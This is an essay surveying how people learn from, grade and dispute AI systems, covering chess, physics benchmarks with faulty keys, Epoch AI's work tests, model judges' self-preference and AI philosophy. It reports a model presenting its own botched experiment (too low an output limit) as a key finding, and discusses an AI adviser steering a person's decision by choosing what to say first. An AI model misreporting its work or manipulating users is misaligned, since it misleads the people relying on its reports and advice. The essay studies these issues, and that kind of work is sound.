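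Professional Go players have learned from AI outside the laboratory. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) analyzed 1.3 million of their moves and found that they learned once they could see an AI program's reasoning process, but not when they could see only its moves. The grandmasters also saw the lines behind AlphaZero's choices. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) found that since 2016 professionals have left more interdependent fights unresolved across the board, as strong programs do. But this trend began around 2008, eight years before the program AlphaGo beat a top professional, so AlphaGo can't explain all of it.

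In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard for machine discoveries. The machine must teach people what it has learned well enough that they perform measurably better than they could by studying alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends this standard for AI systems that do science. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) applied it to a strategy for choosing the most informative examples to learn from. Participants practiced on electrical circuits either by themselves, with machine-generated explanations, or with expert explanations, and then took tests in two related subjects. The machine-generated explanations weren't good enough to teach the strategy.

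### Putting a machine's concept into words

Schut and colleagues avoided verbal explanations because any description would have to use words for concepts people already have. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people should coin new words for machine concepts that only partly overlap with their own. A model's own definitions of such words may not help much. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught language models new words and asked for synonyms. Some of the synonyms seemed unrelated to the new words in people's judgment but had similar effects on the models' behavior.

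Language models also have trouble explaining the moves of a chess engine. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked eight models why the engine Stockfish preferred one move to another. Each model saw four boards where the better move had led to a lasting advantage and four that followed a weaker move, and then had to name features that separated the two groups. Press and Golubev tested these features on new boards, including some where White or Black had started with the better move but later thrown the advantage away.

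One explanation for the advantage was that Black had a pawn on d6. This was true of the good boards and false of the bad ones, but it was also true on a board where the advantage had gone, so it couldn't have been the reason. A feature's score was its lowest accuracy on any one kind of board. The models averaged between 3% and 17%, while tossing a coin for each board would average about 35%. Many features scored zero because they held on every board where the advantage had gone.

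The models did better when they first collected features that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones, and then chose explanations from them. Their averages rose to 17–30%. Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations in 60% of 232 comparisons, though the margin of error includes 50%. When two players judged the same comparison, they agreed only 63% of the time, so even experts who share the aim of winning differ about what explains an advantage.

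### Why chess is a favorable case

Chess has the same test of success for people and AlphaZero. If they choose different moves, they can play on from the position many times and see who wins. A grandmaster therefore has a reason to study a move that looks wrong, even before understanding it. Similarly, 87% of the participants in Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment chose to copy the player with the highest score, without knowing whether that player was a machine.

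The grandmasters extended their idea of a sensible move, much as Winch wanted anthropologists to extend their idea of what makes sense. But the grandmasters already knew the aim of chess, while an anthropologist may have to find out what a practice is for.

Even in chess, AlphaZero and a human player can share the aim of winning but reasonably use different criteria to choose a move, because the best choice depends on the expected opponent. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero was trained to play optimally, while people may also exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy. A person may do better with a slightly weaker move that a tired opponent will find hard to answer.

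Lecturers could learn a model's criteria for essays in the same way, by studying examples of its marks and predicting its marks on new essays. Accurate predictions would show that they had learned the criteria, but not that the criteria were worth adopting, because there is no equivalent of a chess game to determine which of two essays is better.

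## When the model's answer shows the human marker to be wrong

When a person and a model disagree about a calculation, someone can redo it to find out who made the mistake. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. They at first marked several correct answers wrong because the human experts' own solutions contained errors. Disagreements about research plans or prose are much harder to settle this way, and model judges often favor their own writing.

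### Marking 50 physics calculations

Physicists contributed the problems and their solutions, often by changing a calculation they had already published. In one problem, models had to adapt a black hole calculation from five dimensions to four. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI. Many solutions were formulas, which can be written in different but equivalent ways, so the researchers added specific values to the questions and compared the resulting numbers.

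With access to the web, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. It had seemed to get several more wrong, but when the researchers examined these answers and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right every time. The paper doesn't work through any of these cases.

The paper describes this recheck only for answers that seemed wrong. If an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, their numbers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to check. Some experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

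Astra's one failure depended partly on what "differential equation" meant. Models had to find a differential equation with at most five terms that would produce a given curve, or answer 0 if none existed. The intended equation included fractional derivatives and a delay, so the curve's slope at each moment depended on its earlier values. Chandra and colleagues admit that this plays on the term and may seem unfair, but they say physicists with imprecise data sometimes have to relax their assumptions too. They would have accepted any equation that fitted the curve well, and no model found one. If the term is read strictly, though, 0 might have been correct.

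For two other problems, the researchers realized after the final runs that they hadn't fully specified the conventions, such as how to normalize a quantity. They then allowed for the conventions the models had used.

### Mistakes in other answer keys

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, give worked examples of such errors. They had physicists review 250 answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol that graders had rejected on four physics tests. One question is about four stars. One observer sees the same angle between every pair of them. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at 90° to each other and star 3 at 135° to both. The question asks for

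(1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄)

where θ₁₄ is the angle that the second observer sees between stars 1 and 4. The answer key gave −√2, and the model gave 2 − √2. The key must be wrong, because a cosine is never greater than 1 and so this ratio can't be negative.

Checking the model's answer takes some relativity. The observer's motion changes the angles but not the value of

(1 − cos θ₁₂)(1 − cos θ₃₄) / [(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃)]

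This equals 1 for the first observer, who sees equal angles, so it also equals 1 for the second. Rearranging it gives

(1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄) = (1 − cos 90°) / (1 − cos 135°) = 1 / (1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2

The reviewer found that the key had the right algebra and then a slip in the final arithmetic.

The reviewers blamed 143 of the rejections on faulty questions or answer keys, 95 on the graders and only 12 on the model. In one grading error, a program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key wrote the same quantity as √6P/18. The count of 12 may understate the model's mistakes, since reviewers blamed the test whenever the question or key was faulty, even if the model's answer was also wrong. The reviewers also saw a preliminary review by an AI system, which could have influenced them.

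### What settling a dispute assumes

Suppose a question says that a ball falls 20 meters, bounces to half that height and falls again. It asks how far the ball has moved when it hits the ground for the second time. The marker's key says 30 meters, and a model answers 40. The model lists the parts of the path as 20 meters down, 10 up and 10 down, and the marker realizes that the key left out the last fall. The disagreement is easy to settle because the marker and the model both took the question to be about the length of the path and accepted the same facts about the ball. The marker also had to be willing to change the key.

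If the key says 20 meters, however, the marker may have wanted the distance between the ball's starting and ending points. Adding up the path again won't settle the disagreement, because each answer is correct for a different reading of the question. Somebody has to find out what the question's author meant, or reword the question.

### How often the marker is the one who is wrong

Even a marker who rarely makes mistakes can be responsible for most disagreements with a good model. Suppose the marker gets a fraction h of yes-or-no questions wrong, the model gets a fraction m wrong, and their errors are independent. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The marker is wrong in this share of their disagreements:

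h(1 − m) / (h(1 − m) + m(1 − h))

| Results on 10,000 questions | Only the marker is wrong | Only the model is wrong | Marker's share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker errs 3% of the time, model 5% | 285 | 485 | 37% |
| Marker errs 3% of the time, model 2% | 294 | 194 | 60% |

The marker is equally reliable in both rows. The share rises because the better model makes fewer mistakes. It exceeds one half once the model's error rate drops below the marker's. A marker who then blamed the model for every disagreement would be wrong about more than half of them.

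These results depend heavily on the assumption that the marker's and the model's errors are independent. In the first row, the marker makes 300 mistakes and the model makes 500, with only 15 in common. If a misleading textbook caused them to share 200 mistakes, the marker alone would be wrong 100 times and the model alone 300 times. The proportion of disagreements in which the marker is wrong would fall to 25%, and nobody could find the 200 shared mistakes by comparing answers. The formula also leaves out cases where the two give different wrong answers, which can happen on questions with numerical answers.

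The formula also requires "wrong" to mean the same thing for both of them. Ansari and colleagues give the example of a question about whether a weight on a spring can ever return to its resting position more quickly when resistance is below a certain critical level. The answer in the key was no, and the model answered yes. At the critical level, the weight settles as fast as it can without overshooting, but with less resistance it may reach the position sooner and swing past it. The reviewer sided with the model because the question didn't mention overshooting. But if the key's author meant "without overshooting", each answer was right on its own reading, and the formula can't be used to determine whose error it was.

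### Epoch AI's test on its own work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports tests of models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. A model's score is the percentage of rubric items its work meets, and the items are those Epoch would apply to an employee's work. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all the physics problems, averaged 65%, as did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch counts 65% as a failure because it would reject such work from an employee or send it back.

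In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who doubted that this was a mistake could raise the limit and rerun the experiment. In another task, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. No calculation can show that a chart is too cluttered, although researchers could time how long readers take to find its main point.

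Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard for employees.

If a model preferred its own cluttered chart to the designer's, neither side's preference would prove the other wrong the way redoing a calculation can. Epoch is entitled to decide what it publishes, so a model that prefers cluttered charts is bad at the job as Epoch defines it. But only evidence from readers could show that Epoch's style is best for them.

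### Model judges and their own writing

Many model judges favor their own writing, but the size of the bias varies widely. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of those answers. The bias ranged from −38% to +90% on one set of questions, so some models underrated themselves. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), every judge favored its own output. Models built on Qwen also seemed to favor one another in 9 of 12 pairings, but with even odds for each pairing, chance alone would produce at least nine about 7% of the time.

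Feedbagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones* summarizes simulations of hiring in 24 occupations. In these simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who didn't.

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should rate its own answers higher. To allow for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's scores for its own answers with "gold judgments", which stand in for the answers' actual quality. Suppose a model gives its own answers an average of 8 and a rival's answers 6. If the gold judgments put its own answers at 7.5, its bias is 0.5 points rather than the full 2-point gap. But the gold judgments reflect somebody's criteria too. If bullet points lower an answer's gold score but raise the model's score, this method will record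 a difference in criteria as bias.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) raises the similar possibility that a model may write in a certain style because it rates that style highly. Researchers could test this by rewriting human answers in the model's style without changing their content. If the model then rated the rewritten answers as highly as its own, it would be favoring the style and not the author.

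Style can't be the whole explanation, however. *UDA* reports that large models favor their own answers less when they see the authors' real names, while smaller models favor theirs more. Adding a name doesn't change an answer's style or quality.

### Four explanations for a disagreement

A disagreement between a person and a model may come from a slip, different information, different weights or a different criterion. Each would show up differently if somebody tested for it:

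| Explanation | How it would show itself | What could settle it without relying on either party's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | One party withdraws the answer when somebody points out the faulty step | Redoing the calculation, measurement or experiment |
| Different information | The verdicts converge when both parties have the same material | Checking the facts and giving them to both |
| Different weights | Both respond to the same features but change their verdicts at different points | An independent measure of success, such as winning at chess |
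| A different criterion | Changing one feature affects one party's verdict and never the other's | An independent measure of success, or a clearer question if the wording caused the difference |

Extra information can cause errors as well as prevent them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved one of Chandra and colleagues' problems without web access but got it wrong with web access, because it took its starting data from a related paper instead of using the data given in the question. The researchers ran each version only once, so the difference could have been chance.

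It can also be hard to tell a slip from a different understanding of the question. In another of Ansari and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found that three diagrams had symmetry factors of 48, 16 and 128. The question asked for their sum, which is 192, but in all four attempts the model added their reciprocals and got about 0.09. A careless slip wouldn't normally happen four times in a row. Physicists usually multiply a diagram's contribution by the reciprocal of its symmetry factor, so the model may have interpreted the question as asking for the sum of the reciprocals. Given the question's wording, the answer was still wrong.

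Experiments can reveal that human evaluators and a model use different criteria or weights, but they can't show which are right unless the practice has an independent measure of success. For example, somebody could make a chart gradually more crowded and record when Epoch's designers and a model each start to object. This would measure the difference between their thresholds without showing which is right. It can also be hard to tell whether a model gives a criterion very little weight or doesn't use it at all. A model that objects only to extremely crowded charts would seem to ignore clutter when judging ordinary ones.

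A disagreement may have more than one explanation. Some of the federal judges who avoided the damages cap, for instance, had confused the dates and may also have thought the cap unjust. Even physicists often disagree about the source of an error. In Ansari and colleagues' study, two reviewers classified each of 196 rejected answers as an error by the test, the grader or the model. They disagreed on 56, which a third review settled.

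### What judging in both directions requires

People and models can correct each other only if either can turn out to be wrong. They must be answering the same question and have a check that neither controls. They must also agree about enough other things to identify what they disagree about, as Davidson argued.

A concession by either side is not enough to settle a dispute, because a chatbot may be giving in to pressure, and a model's fluent explanation could persuade a marker to abandon a correct key. It is safer for someone to redo the disputed step before reading either side's argument. For two other physics tests, Ansari and colleagues asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the official solution. Cooper, by contrast, could see the models' judgments when she rechecked her ratings of philosophical critiques. Markers should also recheck a sample of the answers on which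 they and the model agree, to catch any mistakes they share.

Under these conditions, judging in both directions can show that a particular answer is wrong or that a question has more than one reasonable reading. It can also show, over many settled disputes, how often each side is right about that kind of question. Astra's results in physics are a good reason to recheck the key when Astra disagrees with it about a calculation, but they give Epoch little reason to change its reading of a chart.

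## Extending human standards to philosophical questions people have not settled

People and models can settle a disagreement about physics by redoing the calculation, but they can't check answers to many philosophical questions this way, and people often haven't agreed on the answers. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith argues that advanced AI systems will have to answer some of these questions anyway, occasionally with nobody to ask. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself.

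### From familiar cases to unfamiliar ones

People learn concepts such as honesty, harm and manipulation from familiar cases. Developers want AI systems to use these concepts too, but the systems will face decisions that no person has faced, because they will know more and be able to do more. Like the pupil who learned "add 2", a system could agree with people about every familiar case and then judge new ones differently, but unlike the pupil's teacher, people would not know the right answers in advance.

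Carlsmith considers extending human standards to unsettled questions a philosophical problem, because much of philosophy consists of working out how concepts apply to strange cases. He suspects that the problem often has no objectively correct solution, particularly in ethics. For example, people who wonder whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments could extend their existing moral views in several ways. They may care which extension an AI system adopts, even if they can't describe the one they want. If no extension is objectively correct, teaching a system ethics would be less like teaching it mathematics, where all rational beings might reach the same results, and more like bringing it up in a culture.

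He concludes that AI systems need to be good at "human-like philosophy", the kind that people would endorse on reflection, and also disposed to do it. He expects the ability to come with general progress, since a superintelligent system could work out how people would extend a concept, but the system might still extend the concept differently itself. GPT-4o showed a modest gap of this kind. It could predict the votes of Fuller's fictional judges, but didn't always reach the same votes when it applied their philosophies itself.

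This disposition may be unusually hard to train because ethical views, unlike forecasts, can never be checked against what happens on a given date. Philosophers can observe that opinion has moved toward a view, but that doesn't make the view right. Carlsmith suggests training systems on good examples of people extending a concept when a real case required it. He would also let systems reflect on their principles under controlled conditions, so researchers can see what the systems conclude.

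### An adviser who can predict the answer

Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. In an invented case, a woman asks an AI system whether she should take a job abroad. The system can predict that she will accept if it begins with the salary and decline if it begins with her elderly mother. Everything it would tell her is true, and it has to choose some order. A human friend would also have to choose an order, but wouldn't know how it would affect her decision.

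The ordinary concept of manipulation could extend to this case in at least three ways:

- Speakers manipulate only if they mislead or pressure someone. The system may then choose either order, and with it the woman's decision.
- Speakers manipulate whenever they know what decision their words will produce. The system then can't advise her at all.
- Speakers manipulate if they choose their words in order to produce a particular decision. The system may then advise her, provided it chooses the order on other grounds.

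Under all three rules, a friend is at fault for inventing a rumor about the employer, knowing that it will keep the woman at home, but not for giving honest advice without any particular result in mind. People haven't had to choose between the rules because their friends can't predict them this well. The system could ask the woman which order she prefers, but it might also foresee how each way of asking would affect her reply. Carlsmith adds that some cases will be too complicated for people to understand, and that in others there will be no time to ask.

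He doesn't think most philosophical mistakes would be disastrous, since people make them constantly and carry on. People also don't need subtle philosophy to see that an AI system shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives. He worries more about manipulation because, even while people are trying to solve these problems, they will probably depend on systems that can manipulate them.

### How two people can start together and end apart

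Philosophers usually extend a concept by comparing a principle with particular cases and adjusting one to fit the other. A philosopher might define knowledge as justified true belief, then imagine a man who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. His belief is true and justified, but most people would say he doesn't know the time. The philosopher can revise the definition or, less plausibly, give up the judgment about the man. When principles and judgments fit together, they are in reflective equilibrium. As Carlsmith describes the method, judgments about cases carry limited weight, so a philosopher may give one up to keep a simple and appealing principle.

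Suppose Ana and Ben are equally confident of the same three claims:

1. Painful experiments on human infants are wrong, even if they would save lives.
2. Painful experiments on pigs are permissible if they would save lives.
3. Only a difference in mental capacities can justify protecting one creature more than another.

They then learn that a pig's mental capacities are at least equal to a young infant's, so they can't keep all three. Ana keeps the principle and gives up her judgment about pigs. Ben keeps both judgments and replaces the principle with one that gives special protection to human beings. Both now have consistent views, and neither overlooked a fact or made a logical mistake. Ana gives more weight to simple principles, while Ben gives more to judgments about cases.

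Next they hear of a plan to experiment on intelligent aliens. Ana objects immediately because she thinks the aliens' mental capacities make it wrong to experiment on them. Ben's new principle doesn't cover aliens, but the plan appalls him, so he extends the principle to protect anyone who can reason. He and Ana now reach the same verdict about aliens on different grounds, and they still disagree about pigs. They may have begun with slightly different moral concepts or extended the same ones differently, and Carlsmith thinks there is often no clean line between the two.

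AI systems might help people find such equilibria. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) expects these systems to explore thousands of ways of combining judgments and to help establish which positions can reach a rational equilibrium. This could expose positions that nobody can make consistent. But it would rule out neither Ana's view nor Ben's, and people would still have to choose between them.

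### The hopeful case

Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest post for the research organization Forethought. The author sees about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks that even if they didn't, they would probably get closer than people do.

Progress could be fast because philosophers rarely have to wait for physical experiments. A world with superintelligent systems would also have an enormous amount of intellectual labor available for inventing better methods. The post also draws an analogy with evolution. People know things they can't verify directly, such as that stars beyond the visible universe still exist. Evolution gave them this ability only as a by-product of selecting for reproduction, so developers who aim for it deliberately should do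 better.

The analogy is stronger for stars than for disputed philosophical questions. Developers can aim for correct philosophical answers only if they can recognize some, and experts disagree about many of the likely candidates.

In the post's most modest scenario, "GPT10" and "Claude 8" are upgraded versions of current models. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models' philosophical answers above those of most undergraduates and below those of doctoral students. The upgraded models state objections and distinctions more sharply than the best philosophers, but they don't converge on the hardest questions. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the world would probably still miss out on most of the future's potential value, though its decision-makers would be sensible and take moral questions seriously.

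In a more ambitious plan, called the escalating ladder, philosophers grade AI systems on philosophical skill, regardless of the conclusions the systems reach. Developers use the grades to build better systems, which grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if each generation can recognize better philosophy than it can produce.

Under another plan, proposed by Carl Shulman, developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuitions or simplicity. They would see which systems did best on questions with checkable answers, then trust those systems on the rest. For Ana and Ben's disagreement, they would test whether reasoners who favor simple principles make better forecasts or discover more mathematics. Even if they do, simplicity may be a good guide to physics and a poor one to the treatment of pigs.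 Bentham's Bulldog accepts that reaching the right moral view may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

The post recommends trusting answers on which different methods agree. Agreement between AI systems would be good evidence if they made independent mistakes, but systems that learned from the same texts may make similar ones. On most assignments in Corsi and colleagues' marking study, the three models' marks were either all above or all below the human mark.

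Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog differ about what AI philosophy should achieve. Suppose a highly skilled system concluded that people are badly wrong about pigs, and people still disagreed after long reflection. Bentham's Bulldog could regard the conclusion as a discovery, whereas Carlsmith would have reason to suspect that the system had stopped doing human-like philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the biggest difficulty is finding answers that nobody can verify, while Carlsmith worries more about getting a system to use a way of reasoning it already understands. Still, Carlsmith leaves open that human-like philosophy may also be objectively correct, and Bentham's Bulldog allows that there may be no moral facts.

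### Whose reflection counts

Ana and Ben would each endorse their own view on reflection, so "the philosophy that people would endorse" doesn't identify a single view. Carlsmith accepts this and compares it to the familiar question of whose values an AI system should have. He assumes only that the answer is some person or group of people. That is reasonable in an essay about the structure of the problem, but a developer has to choose whose reasoning to train on. A system that learned from people like Ana how to extend moral concepts would seem human-like to her and subtly wrong to Ben.

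A second objection is that resemblance to people matters less if a question has an objective answer. Nobody wants a model to copy common human mistakes about probability, and if there is a correct ethical view about pigs, a system that reached it by reasoning unlike ours would still be right. But people would have trouble recognizing that it was right. They can run a checker on a proof that nobody understands, but they can assess an ethical argument only with their own judgment and that of other systems. Philosophers also disagree about which questions have objective answers, so developers can't sort the questions and apply a different standard to each kind.

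### The counterexample game

Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested models on a basic part of this work in *The Counterexample Game*. They began with simple definitions of 20 concepts, including friend, game and lying. One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another copy repaired the definition, and the cycle repeated. In one version, Claude Opus 4.5 did both jobs for ten rounds at a time. The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 of its counterexamples without knowing which round they came from. Opus judged the same 60.

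The first definition of a game was "an activity done for fun". Opus proposed a stressed professional who plays poker without enjoying it, and Opus and all five people accepted this as a valid counterexample. A later counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people rejected it because they didn't think such play was a game, while the fifth found it plausible. Opus accepted it on the grounds that such play counts as a game among psychologists and game theorists and in ordinary usage. The rubric for rating philosophical critiques in LMCA gives no credit for appeals to authority, but ordinary usage is relevant to what an ordinary word means.

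The five people gave 300 verdicts in total. The reported figures imply that these compared with Opus's verdicts as follows:

| | Opus accepted | Opus rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepted | 84 | 12 |
| Person rejected | 96 | 108 |

The people accepted 32% of the counterexamples on average and Opus accepted 60%. When a person accepted one, Opus nearly always did too, but it also accepted almost half of those that a person rejected.

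By Cohen's kappa, Opus seems to agree with people slightly better than they agree with one another, averaging 0.33 with each person compared with 0.27 between pairs of people. But the average percentage of matching verdicts was lower with Opus, at 64% compared with 68%. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is higher between people because they reject most counterexamples. Two people who each accept 32% would match about 56% of the time by chance, while such a person and Opus would match only 46% of the time. The correction therefore raises Opus's kappa relative to people's, and partly hides how much more readily Opus accepts counterexamples.

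Opus had also written the counterexamples it was judging, so some of its leniency may come from the preference many model judges show for their own writing. Either explanation would be a problem for the escalating ladder, because if philosophers handed the grading to a judge like this one, the next generation could earn credit for many objections the philosophers would have rejected.

The five people disagreed with each other, which makes it harder to say what standard Opus should have matched. One definition of accusing was "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three people accepted the counterexample, a fourth thought the definition already covered it, and the fifth pointed out that the definition was ambiguous. The mother says the child did something that was in fact wrong, but she doesn't say that it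 was wrong. If people with philosophical training disagree about everyday cases like this one, they will probably also disagree about an AI adviser that can predict its listener's decisions.

Repeating the cycle didn't produce much better definitions. In a longer test, three other models took turns at random for 50 rounds, and the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus rated the definitions as slightly more accurate over the first two rounds, with no further improvement after that. The share of counterexamples it accepted fell from 48% to 9%, but the models were mostly adding lists of special cases, so the drop doesn't show that the definitions had become hard to fault. Drucker and Mahowald didn't have people play the game for comparison. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

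### Essays for philosophers to judge

The AI Philosophy Competition will test newer models on whole essays. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organized it with funding from Forethought. Entrants had until October 31, 2026, to submit up to three essays written mainly by AI, with a report on how they produced each one. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Kenny Easwaran, and results are due at the end of January 2027. The first prize is $3,000, and another $5,000 is available for creative methods.

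The winning essays will suggest what people can get from models when they try hard and submit only their best results, but they won't show how good a typical AI-written essay is. Since every entry is mainly AI-written, the judges also can't compare the entries blindly with essays by people. A 2027 prize in the philosophy of mind may come closer to such a comparison. Entrants may use AI and must remove anything that would reveal whether they did (Weinberg, 2026, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*).

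Judges' standards may also change as they get used to AI. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study in which 16 philosophers assessed anonymous philosophical responses and discussed AI's role in philosophy. As the philosophers increasingly recognized the models' formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. As with the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed, it is unclear whether they were working out what they had always valued or changing the standard so that the models would not meet it.

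### Whether it matters who wrote an argument

Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* sets out the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's July 2026 argument that readers have a reason to prefer philosophy written by people. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers don't have time to check everything themselves, so they need evidence about which arguments deserve attention, and he thinks an expert's authorship provides some. Experts choose words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of, while someone approving a model's draft can easily leave in a word that is only roughly right. He concludes that journals should reject AI-written submissions, though he doesn't oppose every use of AI in writing.

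Dale Miller replied that publication in a leading journal is already such strong evidence of quality that the author hardly matters. Another reader objected that published papers vary greatly, even in top journals. Who is right depends on how strict the journal is. Suppose 30% of experts' papers and 5% of AI-written ones are worth reading, and a journal accepts 80% of the worthwhile papers from each group. The share of *published* papers worth reading then depends on how many of the others get through:

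| Author | Journal accepts 10% of the other papers | Journal accepts 1% of the other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 77% | 97% |
| AI | 30% | 81% |

Knowing who wrote a paper still helps a lot in judging whether it is worthwhile after the lenient journal publishes it. It helps much less after the strict journal does, as Miller thought, and it wouldn't help at all if models' papers were worthwhile as often as experts' papers.

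Eli Alshanetsky agreed that experts' word choices are valuable but doubted that journals could require human authorship. Without a public way to verify authorship, editors would have to rely on authors' promises and their own sense of what sounds human, which would favor people they already trust. Authorship is hard to verify. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Maximilian Noichl estimates that 12% of philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, but the figure changes with the detection software and its settings.

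Matthew Braham asked whether people should ignore an AI system's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. Anthropic's proof followed in November 2026. Braham later noted that a mathematician had used a Claude model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture and that other mathematicians had begun checking the result. He asked why philosophy should be any different. Patrick Lin answered that philosophers usually can't check a result the way mathematicians can, and that people using AI could produce arguments faster than philosophers could reply to them. Braham replied that some philosophical results are checkable, such as a demonstration that a theory collapses into the one it was meant to replace. Authorship should matter less for these results than for an essay about pigs, where readers have to trust the writer to have noticed and weighed the relevant considerations.

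In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Goldstein explains in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, much like a heavy-handed supervisor. Later that month, the journal banned such articles, as Daily Nous reports in *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.

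The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science (BJPS 2026) bases its restrictive AI policy on the idea that persons do philosophy for other persons, in order to understand and not merely to generate truths. This reason doesn't depend on how well models write, so an editor who accepts it could reject an AI-written paper even if it were the best submission that year.
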